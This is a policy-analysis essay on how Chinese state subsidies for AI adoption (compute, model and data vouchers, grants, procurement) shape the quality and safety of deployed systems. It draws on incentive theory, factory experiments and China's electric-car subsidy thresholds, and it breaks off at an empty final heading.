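# How state adoption subsidies shape the quality and safety of deployed AI: the Chinese record

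## How China pays for AI adoption

An adoption subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of buying or using a technology, rather than of inventing or producing it. China's central and local governments subsidize AI adoption by refunding part of companies' bills for computing power or for other firms' AI models, giving grants for showcase projects, buying systems for their own offices and investing state capital in AI companies. They aim to get AI into factories, clinics and government counters across the country, not to build the most capable model. Every scheme has rules about who may claim and for what, and suppliers and buyers adapt to those rules. Designers and evaluators of these subsidies need to ask whether these adaptations produce useful, safe AI or AI that does little more than meet the rules.

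Much of this spending now falls under AI Plus, a national programme that China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released on 26 August 2025 as guidance to every province and ministry. The programme covers six fields (science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation). It aims for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are phones, computers, cars, robots and home appliances with AI built in. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The State Council calls for more fiscal support and fuller use of government funding and procurement, but gives no sum. In a separate clause, it tells officials to strengthen security in models, data, infrastructure and applications.

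### What "penetration" measures

The State Council set targets for AI penetration rates without defining the numerator or the denominator. Geopolitechs' newsletter analysis *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* describes the target as a usage rate. Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025) takes the 90% to cover nearly every industry and organisation, plus most individual users. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher, writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that he asked a number of people, some of them Chinese and trained in law or policy, whether the rates apply to the six fields or to the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most added that the text isn't clear.

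For the first several months after the target was set, the numerator was no better defined. Chinese ministries did not introduce a series of national standards for defining, grading and testing AI devices until 2026, as 中国电子报, an electronics-industry newspaper, reported.

Officials have since published widely differing adoption rates. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that drafted AI Plus, gave the highest, above 80% in "key industries", according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). In the same week, an industry ministry official put the rate for larger manufacturers at just over 30%, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives a China Internet Network Information Center count of 700 million users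 in June 2026, or a little over 50% of people. Another figure, which China Innovation Watch traced to the market-research firm IDC, put penetration of AI and agents among industrial enterprises at 47.5% in 2025, up from 9.6% a year earlier.

IDC and the ministry probably counted different things. Otherwise, their figures would mean that a good part of Chinese industry gave up AI in 2026. Only the IDC figure refers to agents, and none of the four figures covers devices.

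All of these rates also count a firm or a person once, however little they use AI. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026), a fuller account of the June figures, reports that 76% of users ask generative AI questions and 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides. Measuring the volume of use has problems too. An expert named Zheng, quoted by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), compared judging AI by tokens (the small units of text by which companies often bill for models) to a boss paying the highest salary to whoever uses the most tokens.

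Sheehan concluded that targets like these are more gestures than measurements, which seems right. They can still affect where money goes, however, and an official who must report progress against a loose target can pick whichever count is easiest to raise.

### How the plan turns into local money

Sheehan calls the process "call-and-response". The call is a document like AI Plus, which sets a grand goal and lists hundreds of things to promote or encourage, but doesn't appropriate money or assign duties as an American law would. Ministries, provinces, cities, state firms and universities respond because their leaders expect better performance ratings and faster promotion for doing almost anything to support a technology the top leadership has named. Private companies and investors have usually followed, hoping to benefit from the subsidies.

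Sheehan's examples date from the local spending that followed the 2017 national AI plan. A district branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. An economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. An official's superiors can see a purchase or a fund within the year, but evidence that the software helped anyone takes longer to appear, and the official may have left the post by then.

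In the current round of subsidies, Shanghai's support for AI in manufacturing can be traced to a central plan. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other central bodies published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Many of its goals are numerical: 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical application scenarios, 100 datasets and 1,000 benchmark enterprises by 2027. It also encourages local governments to give firms vouchers for computing power and models. In July, Shanghai's economic commission (上海市经济信息化委) issued its own measures on AI in manufacturing, *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), which cite the January document in their opening line. They offer up to 20 million yuan for work on core technologies and up to 10 million for security tools for industrial models and agents. Yicai Global (2026) reported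 a ceiling of 40 million yuan for firms that rent computing power to develop and deploy such models.

Some of the subsidies that look like a response to the 2025 AI Plus plan began before it. Shanghai published its main voucher programme four weeks before the State Council released the plan, and the southern city of Zhuhai had published a draft in March 2025. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, the NDRC had put compute vouchers into its guidance for a national data-centre scheme after a meeting in December 2023, and many cities and provinces added model vouchers in 2024. Sheehan also acknowledges that officials sometimes use a national plan to claim credit for what was happening anyway.

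Beijing has also tried to restrain the regional response. Nurmamat reported in *China doubles down on AI* that, in the week of the launch, an NDRC official told regions to avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion", while the commission promised to continue the vouchers and pilot consumer subsidies for AI products.

Sheehan doubted in September 2025 that the old approach would still work, mainly for two financial reasons. Local governments had lost much of their income from land sales, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Investment has clearly risen since then, although the newer figures come from a different count. 郑 reports about 250 billion yuan of AI investment in the first half of 2026 alone, 82% more than in all of 2025. Local governments still seem to be short of money, and MERICS, a German institute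 that studies China, describes those joining AI Plus that way. A city in that position has some reason to like vouchers, which cost it little until somebody claims them.

### The instruments

Shanghai's July 2025 programme combines nearly every instrument. Its three kinds of voucher are worth 1 billion yuan in total, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* (Jin, 2025) reports a total of 10 billion yuan because it overstates each voucher total tenfold, an easy mistake when converting from the Chinese unit 亿 (100 million).

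The vouchers are in effect partial refunds. When a company rents computing power, the city covers up to 30% of the rent, so a 600-million-yuan fund can support rentals of 2 billion yuan or more. Model vouchers refund up to half the cost of using another company's model, whether the buyer calls it over the internet or installs a private copy. Each claim is capped at 5 million yuan, so 60 claims at the maximum would use up the fund for model vouchers. Data vouchers do the same for text and other material that developers use to train or adapt models.

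Individual firms usually receive modest sums. The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts a typical compute voucher at $140,000 to $200,000. That is enough to train a small specialised model or offset a start-up's running costs, but far too little to train a large general-purpose model.

Project grants pay a share of the approved cost of a demonstration. Free deployment covers the whole price for a time. Shanghai's closest equivalent is a full refund of computing rent for up to a year, which the city and its districts fund together under the Chinese text of the programme, 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025). In public procurement, the government is the customer. State investment funds, which buy shares in AI companies, are a borderline case of adoption subsidy because they mostly help firms to produce and reach the user only indirectly. They also involve the largest sums, as in Hangzhou's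 draft plan of April 2025, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025).

| Instrument | What the government pays for | One sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute voucher | Part of the rent for AI computing power | 600 million yuan, Shanghai | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Model voucher | Part of the bill for another company's model | 300 million yuan, Shanghai | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Data voucher | Part of the price of data for building AI | 100 million yuan, Shanghai | Shanghai Municipal Government |
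| Project grant | Up to 20% of a demonstration project | Up to 10 million yuan each, Shanghai | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Free deployment | The whole cost for a limited time | Up to 100% of computing rent for a year, Shanghai | 上海市经济信息化委 |
| Public procurement | The full price, as the customer | 2.75 million yuan, a Beijing police branch | Sheehan |
| State investment fund | Shares in AI companies | Over 100 billion yuan, Hangzhou's goal for 2025 | *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* |

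### Quality, safety, capture and fraud

Quality means how well a deployed system does the user's task, net of its cost. Safety means how far the system avoids harm to users and others, including security failures, data leaks and dangerous errors. A system can have either without the other. For example, a customer-service agent might settle most complaints in a minute but also give out a stranger's address to anyone who phrases the request cleverly, which makes it useful but unsafe. A district office chatbot that answers every question with the office's telephone number is harmless, but it doesn't help anyone.

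Subsidy capture means designing a product, firm or claim to qualify for public money instead of to serve a user, and it may be legal. In the March 2025 draft of *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025), Zhuhai proposed to refund up to 50% of a firm's computing bill, or up to 60% if the firm had registered a generative AI or "deep synthesis" service with the state. A company with a bill of 10 million yuan could therefore raise its maximum refund from 5 million to 6 million yuan by building and registering a trivial chatbot that no customer asked for, without making any false statement in its application.

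Subsidy fraud is capture through false statements, such as reporting a sale or use that never happened. Suppose a supplier and a customer sign a 2-million-yuan contract for model use that never takes place. The customer claims half the price from the city, the supplier returns the customer's payment, and the two split the million yuan. An inspector who asks for usage records has a fair chance of catching them. Stopping the trivial chatbot would require a change in the rules, because it exists and has its registration number.

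Some buyers also engage in box-ticking adoption, which means buying or installing a system so they can report it, with little regard for whether it is used. A bureau could take delivery of a server with a model already installed, announce that it has adopted AI, and leave the machine idle. This would not be fraud, and it would still raise the penetration rate in most of the counts above.

### Where a subsidy selects

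Selection is the effect of a subsidy's rules on which suppliers enter, what they build and which buyers adopt.

Some subsidy rules determine which suppliers can sell at all, and others deter suppliers from taking part. Firms can spend model vouchers only on models that the developer has registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Sheehan observes that the best Chinese start-ups have traditionally avoided subsidies and government pilots because these bring paperwork and entanglement. This is one close observer's judgement, unsupported by figures. If it is right, a demanding application process drives away some of the suppliers a city would most like to have and keeps those that are good at applications.

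Subsidy rules can also influence which technology buyers choose. A particularly clear example comes from Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, in 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). The city's districts generally refund up to 30% of a contract for "autonomous" computing, which in practice means domestic technology, and up to 10% for any other kind, to a limit of 500,000 yuan a year. At the maximum rates, and below the limit, a buyer pays 70% of the list price for the domestic service and 90% for its rival. The domestic service therefore stays cheaper until its list price is about 29% higher (0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.29). Users lose nothing if the domestic service is just as good, but if it is slower or harder to program, the subsidy gives them a financial reason to accept those drawbacks.

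Shanghai's call for subsidy claims, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (上海市经济信息化委, 2026), limits the compute voucher to computing and excludes storage, networking and security services. A firm that spends more on protecting its system therefore gets no more from this voucher.

A refund suits buyers that can pay the rest of the bill and have staff to file the claim. Political pressure tends to move a different group. Sheehan notes that the Party finds state-owned enterprises the easiest companies to mobilise, and that they are not known for technical talent or for adopting new technology quickly. State firms and local governments rushed to adopt the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025. A few months later, the ChinAI newsletter, quoted by Sheehan, found that the adoption was "shallow, narrow, and slow".

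### Two expectations

The hopeful view is that subsidies help a useful technology get past its early costs. Fitting AI into a factory's routines is slow and takes skilled people, and the first firms to try it make mistakes that later ones can avoid. A voucher lets a small company experiment without an AI team of its own. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that China has used the same formula, a national priority plus competing local subsidies, in steel, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. Sheehan, who watched the 2015 "Internet Plus" campaign up close, accepts that many individual projects in such drives are waste, "bridges to nowhere", but still thinks the overall effort can be worthwhile if the technology has broad enough uses and the economic gain is large enough.

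The other view is that subsidies reward whatever is easiest to claim them for. If nobody tests the agents, 1,000 that work poorly still meet a target of 1,000, and everyone from the supplier to the mayor gets credit for reaching it. The worry exists within China too. Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy told Xinhua that AI should spread steadily in education, healthcare and public governance, without a rush to follow the trend or a preference for concepts over results.

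Suppose a system costs *P* and is worth *V* to its buyer, and the government refunds a share *s* of the price. A buyer spending its own money takes the system when *V* > (1 − *s*)*P*. With a 30% refund, it still turns down anything worth less than 70% of the price, so having to pay the rest is a rough test of quality. The subsidy changes decisions only for systems worth between (1 − *s*)*P* and *P*, since the buyer would have paid full price for anything worth more. Those systems are worth less to the buyer than they cost, so subsidizing them makes sense for the public only if other people gain at least the shortfall, for example because later adopters learn from them or because prices fall.

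The test weakens as *s* rises. At a 100% refund, the buyer will accept nearly any system that is worth the effort of installing. The test also weakens when the buyer gets something besides *V* from the purchase, such as a better performance mark for an official or a secret rebate from the supplier. It does not test for safety, because when a system leaks customers' records, much of the harm falls on the customers, and the buyer does not count that part. A voucher could therefore bring a useful system to thousands of firms, as its supporters hope, even if that system leaks customers' records.

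## Choosing what to pay for: inputs, purchases, use or results

A city that wants a factory to use AI can pay for the ingredients of a system, for its purchase, for each use of it or for what it achieves. Suppose the factory wants cameras and a model that spot faulty parts. The city could attach its money in any of these ways:

| Basis | What the city pays towards | Proof it needs | An easy way to game it |
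|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Rent for the computing that trains the model | A rental contract and invoices | Rent more computing than the job needs |
| Purchases | The price of the finished system | A contract, payment and delivery | Inflate the price, or leave the system idle |
| Use | Each image the system checks | The supplier's usage log | Run the same images through twice |
| Results | Each drop in faulty parts reaching customers | Fault rates before and after, and a reason to credit the system | Pick a bad month as the starting point |

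Payments lower in the table are tied more closely to the city's real aim. They also take more work to verify, except that use is easy to count because suppliers already meter it for billing.

Seven-tenths of Shanghai's voucher money pays for inputs, namely computing and data. Shenzhen refunds up to 50% of a contract to rent computing for training large models, to a limit of 10 million yuan, and up to 60% for start-ups, according to Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development*. Officials can check such a claim from a contract and a bank record. But the refund grows with the computing bill, so a firm that solves its problem with a small model gets less than one that solves the same problem using more computing than it needs. The start-up rate is worth another million yuan on a contract of 10 million, which gives an established firm good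 reason to register a new subsidiary and have it sign the contract.

A city that subsidizes purchases needs to know that the reported price is real. Shanghai bases its model vouchers on what its municipal government calls the "ratified" contract value, so someone has to accept the figure before the city pays. This helps prevent inflated prices, but the city could still pay for a system that nobody uses after delivery. Shenzhen also subsidizes sellers, offering up to 3 million yuan to companies whose AI computers, phones or wearable devices reach a certain annual sales volume, whether or not the owners use the AI in them.

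Payment for use is newer. In July 2026 Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, opened a platform that applies the subsidy when a company calls a model, at rates of up to 65% on top of a bulk-buying discount, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). A small firm doesn't have to pay the full price first and file a claim later. The industry is also settling on tokens consumed, rather than calculations per second, as the unit for rating computing, according to the Shanghai government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026).

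However, a token count measures how long a text is, not how useful it is. Suppose one model answers a customer's letter for 1 yuan and a wordier one charges 3 yuan for an equally good answer. Switching to the concise model saves a firm 2 yuan a letter at full price but only 0.70 yuan after a 65% refund, and the wordy model brings in three times as much subsidy. Pointless queries are less of a worry, because a buyer that still pays 35% of the bill has no reason to run them unless the supplier secretly gives that money back.

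None of these vouchers pays for results. To reward the factory for making fewer faulty parts, the city would need a fair starting fault rate and a way to separate the cameras' effect from that of, say, a better steel supplier. The factory would also have to fund the system itself and wait to learn whether the city will pay, which is hard on the small firms that vouchers are supposed to help. Measuring results makes more sense for large awards, such as Shanghai's grants of up to 20 million yuan for industrial AI. Sending an engineer for a week to check whether the product works costs almost nothing compared with 20 million yuan, but it could cost more than a small firm's entire refund. So a city could reasonably hold back part of a large grant until the results are in, and pay thousands of small buyers based on use.

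### What happens to the part nobody measures

Whichever basis a city chooses, it pays for something it can count, but the supplier also has work to do that isn't counted. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of what happens then. It starts with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay may well make teachers work harder at basic skills, but critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. Similarly, a worker on piece rates may produce more goods but of lower quality.

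The same mathematics applies to a software supplier that has to get its system running at as many sites as possible, which the city counts and pays for, and keep customers' data safe, which the city doesn't see. The supplier adds sites until one more would cost as much as it earns. It protects data only as much as it would have without the payments, for the sake of its reputation or its engineers' pride. If both jobs need the same engineers, adding sites leaves them less time for safety work, so they do less of it.

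Leaving aside the supplier's dislike of risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here α is the payment for one more unit of the measured job. B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of the measured and the unmeasured job, respectively, is worth to the payer. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one job raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of the unmeasured job raises the cost of the next unit of that same job. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

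Suppose one more unit of deployment is worth 100 yuan to the city, one more unit of safety work is worth 150, and each unit of deployment displaces 0.4 units of safety work. The city should then pay 100 − (0.4 × 150) = 40 yuan per unit of deployment, rather than the full 100. If each unit displaces 0.8 units of safety work, its net value is 100 − (0.8 × 150) = −20 yuan, and the city would do better not to reward deployment at all.

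Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat fee is better than any bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, when the job is worthless if the unmeasured part goes undone and the worker can shift effort freely between the parts. They assume the worker will do a fair amount without a bonus, which is reasonable for an established software firm but much less so for a new company set up to collect vouchers.

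Safety is usually the unmeasured part. A leak may come to light years later or never, and a usage meter counts a call that exposes a patient's record the same as any other. In the formula, however, if work on one job makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best payment rises above B₁. Some safety work fits this case. An engineer who reduces a medical assistant's wrong answers makes it both more useful and less dangerous, so a city that pays for use gets part of its safety without paying extra. Access controls, activity logs and tests against attackers, however, take engineers away from features that users notice, so strong payment for use probably does the most harm to that work.

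The 1991 paper contains three remedies besides weaker pay. The payer can monitor quality, so that less of the work goes unmeasured. It can split the work, giving easily measured tasks to one party with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. In a subsidy scheme, that could mean paying the supplier by use and paying an independent laboratory a flat fee to attack the product. Or the payer can prohibit some activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict workers' private business more tightly when it cannot measure and reward their main job well, and they explain much of bureaucracy's rigidity this way.

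### Clocks and alarms in Fujian

The best direct test of paying for quantity comes from Chinese factories. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at five firms in Fujian province that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The firms inspected quality lightly and couldn't trace a faulty unit to the person who made it. The researchers offered 126 workers a bonus for quantity, worth around 40% of base pay, and hired inspectors to check every unit in secret. Output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

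A rise of that size in the defect rate can still leave the factory better off. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 units were faulty before the bonus (an invented figure). With the bonus, the same workers would make about 1,162 units, 40 of them faulty, which is 142 more good units and 20 more bad ones. Leaving out the cost of the bonus, the factory gains unless a bad clock does more than seven times as much harm as a good clock does good. That much harm is unlikely from a clock but possible from a system that leaks medical records.

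Nearly all of the effect came from workers on a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects, and Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same split in the journal version. The piece-rate workers had already been hurrying. By analogy, a subsidy for volume might do little further damage in a market where a price war has already led suppliers to cut the work that nobody measures. Such a market isn't any safer, since its suppliers may already be taking less care.

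Earlier studies had found weak trade-offs between quantity and quality, or none, plausibly because, as Hong and colleagues suggest, the employer could see the quality in most of them. In a well-known study by Edward Lazear, car-windscreen fitters earned piece rates but had to replace any faulty windscreen at their own expense. An earlier experiment with a quantity bonus in one of the Fujian factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe it. This suggests that a city offering a subsidy might protect quality by inspecting products, even if it pays nothing extra for quality. It is unclear how far a result from clock-making applies to software. The experiment is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it would be.

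### Three systems and one voucher

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about the people who do the work. A subsidy also depends on buyers, who may reject poor work even when the city can't see it. Suppose three systems each cost 100,000 yuan and the city refunds half.

| System | Worth to the buyer | Buyer's gain at full price | Buyer's gain with the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
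| B | 60,000 | −40,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 0 | −100,000 | −50,000 |

At full price, only A sells. The voucher makes B worth buying too, but a buyer who needs one system and can judge them still chooses A, because it yields a gain of 70,000 yuan, compared with 10,000 for B. B sells only where A isn't available or doesn't suit the buyer.

C can sell only by colluding with the buyer. The buyer pays 100,000 yuan and collects 50,000 from the city. The vendor spends 5,000 on something that looks like a system and secretly hands 70,000 back. The buyer gains 20,000 and the vendor 25,000, all of it public money.

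A buyer with a real use for A would turn this offer down, because A is worth 70,000 to it after the voucher. So at this price C mostly attracts firms with no use for a working system, including any that exist only to make claims. But the two parties to a sham can write any price into the contract. If they write 200,000 yuan, the city refunds 100,000 and they have 95,000 to share, which is enough to tempt even a buyer that needs A. A limit on the size of each claim and a fair chance of getting caught make this less attractive.

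An honest buyer can also choose badly. Suppose it can't tell A from B and takes each to be worth 90,000 yuan, the average of the two. At the full price of 100,000, it buys neither. With the voucher it would pay 50,000 for either, so B's vendor can win the order by cutting its list price by 10,000. The buyer then pays 45,000 for a system worth 60,000 and gains 15,000, when it could have gained 70,000 by buying A. An official who gets credit for the installation has even less reason to find out which system is better.

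A subsidy that cuts every system's price by the same amount widens the range of systems that sell. It reverses the ranking of those systems only if buyers cannot judge quality, collude with vendors or are rewarded simply for adopting.

A percentage refund takes more money off the price of a more expensive system. A fourth system might cost 200,000 yuan and be worth 210,000 to the buyer. At full price, the buyer would gain 10,000 from it, half as much as from A. With a 50% refund, the buyer would gain 110,000 from it and 70,000 from A, so even a competent, honest buyer would switch to it. A voucher for computing alone similarly pushes buyers towards whichever system uses the most computing. A fixed sum for each adopter would avoid this bias, but it would pay as much for the smallest system as for the largest.

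The buyer's ranking may also differ from the public's. If A exposed the buyer's customers to 80,000 yuan of harm and B exposed them to none, the buyer would still choose A, even though A would be worth 40,000 yuan to everyone combined and B 60,000.

### When the seller can change the terms

In the example, list prices mostly stay the same when the subsidy starts. Real suppliers can raise them, and two groups of researchers have worked out who gains when they do.

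Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that sells access to a model and a firm, the deployer, that adapts the model into a product. In the first of two periods, the developer has no rival. It sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be, meaning how much code, documentation and access it provides to make adaptation cheaper. In the second period, a rival enters with a low fee. Openness now helps the rival, because the deployer can reuse public material when it switches. But the more the deployer has used the original model, the less it costs to keep adapting it. In each period, the deployer considers only that period's profit.

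The developer's best plan depends on how strong this learning is:

- With weak learning, it charges the high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer go in the second period.
- With moderate learning, it keeps the high fee but limits openness, so that switching doesn't pay.
- With strong learning, it charges the low fee and opens up further, because heavy early use will keep the customer.

When the government refunds a small fixed sum for each unit of use, the deployer uses the model more, and each extra unit earns more for a developer charging the high fee than for one charging the low fee. A developer that was only just willing to charge the low fee therefore switches to the high one. In the paper's example, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. The deployer's net payment per unit rises from 0.8 to 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, for a model that is also harder to adapt. The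 deployer and its users lose, the developer gains, and total welfare falls even before counting the cost of the subsidy.

A developer that was only just willing to limit its openness responds to the subsidy in the opposite way, by opening up fully. Both developers, the deployer and the users gain, although the calculation again leaves out the public cost.

The subsidy seems to cause this harm only in a narrow range of cases. The paper's formulas and illustrative values imply that it makes the developer abandon the low fee only when the strength of learning is between about 0.180 and 0.187, in a model that covers values from zero to about 0.255. The damage within that range is severe, with the deployer's first-period adaptation work falling by around 40%. Xu and colleagues outline an experiment that could estimate where a real market falls on this scale, but they haven't run it. They also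 find that the low-fee plan can disappear altogether when deployers can carry their experience over to a rival's model, which leaves no low fee for the subsidy to eliminate. Firms that use models through standard, interchangeable connections are probably close to that situation.

Ordinary price rises can happen without such special conditions. Xu and colleagues cite Robert Collinson and Peter Ganong's study of American housing vouchers, in which a more generous voucher raised rents but did little for the quality of the homes. A city that pays for model use should at least record suppliers' prices before and after the scheme starts. A cap on fees might not be enough, since a developer could respond by making its model less open. Xu and colleagues don't test whether conditions on both fees and openness would work.

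### When computing subsidies cost more than they give

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a subsidy for computing. One provider owns a general model. Two competing firms pay the provider to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and pay again each time a customer uses the result. A product's quality is the model's starting quality plus the amount of data the firm adds. Adding data raises the provider's computing costs and the firm's preparation costs, both of which rise faster than the amount of data. The government covers a share of the provider's fine-tuning costs, whereas Shanghai pays the firm that rents the computing, so the paper's subsidy only loosely matches Shanghai's.

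In this model, the subsidy always helps consumers and raises the provider's earnings. Computing gets cheaper, the provider lowers its fine-tuning price, and the firms add more data and sell better products. The firms can end up worse off when computing is expensive, because the provider charges more for everyday use of the improved model and the extra data costs money to prepare.

To judge value for money, Qian and colleagues compare the extra consumer surplus (what customers gain beyond what they pay) with the public spending. The subsidy can come out ahead only if

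c_F + 2c_V < ĉ

where c_F stands for the cost of computing, c_V for the cost of preparing data and ĉ for a cut-off that depends on how the firms compete. If either cost is high, firms add little data even with help, and the city spends more than consumers get back. Preparation counts double. It can be a big item, as when the legal publisher Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 questions for fine-tuning.

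The subsidy rate also matters. In the simplest case, where the two firms don't compete for each other's customers, the paper's formulas give a cut-off of exactly 1. With a computing cost of 0.2 and a preparation cost of 0.3, for a total of 0.8, the net benefit is largest when the government covers a third of the computing cost, and it disappears at about 55%. At a 30% rate, consumers gain 1.15 yuan for every yuan of public money, and at 70% they gain 0.91. The example shows that the rate alone can make a sensible scheme wasteful, but its costs are invented, so it can't settle whether Shenzhen's 50% is too generous.

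Oddly, the case for the subsidy gets stronger as computing gets cheaper, because firms then respond more strongly to it. But cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of preparing data, so a hospital with messy records may still not meet the cut-off. The paper's policy advice partly contradicts its propositions. It recommends computing subsidies for health care and finance because data there are costly to prepare, while the propositions imply that high preparation costs make such subsidies worse value for money.

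The test is also strict, because it excludes the profits of the provider and the firms. A subsidy that fails it may still benefit the economy as a whole, but a city would have to accept that much of the benefit goes to AI companies.

Both models assume that customers respond correctly to quality, that the subsidized use is real, and that nobody buys a system to please a superior. A real scheme has to establish these things. The models also treat the starting quality of the general model as fixed. Most importantly, neither model includes safety, so an application that leaks its users' records still counts as a full gain, and harm to anyone else is left out.

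If each unit of use did some harm to outsiders, a subsidy that raised use would also raise that harm, even where Xu and colleagues find that every company and user gains. Neither model lets suppliers cut security to win more business, so neither can show how much a subsidy would reduce safety.

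## Setting the threshold a product must pass

Most adoption subsidies have an eligibility threshold, a measured level that a product or firm must reach to receive the money. A city might pay only for AI models that score 80% on a test, and pay more for those that score 90%. This keeps public money away from poor products, which buyers can't always recognise. But a supplier at 79% will work very hard for one more point, while a supplier at 81% gets no more subsidy for improving unless it reaches 90%. Suppliers also look for the cheapest way to reach the threshold, which may not be what the city intended.

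China's subsidy for electric cars shows this on a large scale. The central government started it in pilot cities in 2009, had spent 33.4 billion yuan by the end of 2015, and stopped paying at the end of 2022. Officials changed the thresholds almost every year, so researchers can compare the cars that firms built before and after each change.

### The price of one more kilometre

Buyers paid a reduced price and the government reimbursed the carmaker. The reimbursement rose in steps with the car's range, the distance it could travel on one charge. The rules are described in three policy updates from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation: *Adjustment to subsidies for new energy vehicles in China* (2017), *China announced 2019 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2019) and *China announced 2020–2022 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2020). The sums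 below are the central payments for a privately owned battery car, before adjustments for the battery's quality and the car's energy use.

| Year | Shortest range that qualified | Payment at that range | Highest payment | Minimum battery energy density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100 km | 25,000 yuan | 55,000 yuan, from 250 km | None |
| 2017 | 100 km | 20,000 yuan | 44,000 yuan, from 250 km | 90 Wh/kg |
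| 2018 | 150 km | 15,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan, from 400 km | 105 Wh/kg |
| 2019 | 250 km | 18,000 yuan | 25,000 yuan, from 400 km | 125 Wh/kg |
| 2020 | 300 km | 16,200 yuan | 22,500 yuan, from 400 km | 125 Wh/kg |

Energy density is the energy a battery stores for its weight, measured in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). The 2020 rules scheduled cuts in payments for private cars, to 80% of the 2020 level in 2021 and 56% in 2022.

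The 2017 subsidy had a further step at a range of 150 km. A car with a range of 149 km earned 20,000 yuan, and one with a range anywhere from 150 to 249 km earned 36,000.

In *Attribute-based Subsidies and Market Power*, Barwick, Kwon and Li (2024) studied the 40 Chinese cities with the most electric-car sales from 2015 to 2018 and found that carmakers responded to the range cut-offs by clustering their models just above them. In 2016, when the minimum range rose to 100 km and the payment jumped at 150 km, every battery car in their data had a range above 150 km. New payment steps at 300 and 400 km in 2018 produced new clusters at those distances.

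Carmakers increased the range of their cars by fitting bigger batteries and, quite often, by making the rest of the car lighter. They don't seem to have faked the range figures, since laboratories chosen by the government tested every model and the industry ministry published the results. A lighter car goes further on the same battery, but buyers prefer heavier cars, partly for safety, so some of the extra range came from a change they disliked. Lighter cars could make the roads as a whole safer or more dangerous, since they also do less harm to whoever they hit.

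To compare the steps with other designs, Barwick and colleagues estimated what buyers would pay for each feature and what it cost to build. They then simulated the 2017 market under several subsidies, each costing the central government the same 6.33 billion yuan. They judged each subsidy by the gains to buyers and carmakers minus the cost of pollution.

On that measure, the actual stepped subsidy beat an equal payment for every car by 97 million yuan a year. A smoothly rising payment of 24,704 yuan plus 70 yuan per kilometre of range would have gained another 135 million. Under that payment, cars at a cut-off would have become heavier, with smaller batteries, and cars between the cut-offs would have had a reason to add range. A payment per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity would have done best, at 448 million above the equal payment.

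That last result suggests that a subsidy should not always reward performance rather than inputs. Paying for battery capacity, an input, worked better than paying for range, a measure of performance. A carmaker can increase range by shrinking the car, but it can increase capacity only by fitting more battery. The capacity payment also sent more money to expensive models, where high profit margins had kept sales too low. Little of this is likely to carry over to a voucher for computing, because a driver benefits from a bigger battery, whereas a factory gains nothing from renting more computing than its job needs.

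### What the thresholds achieved

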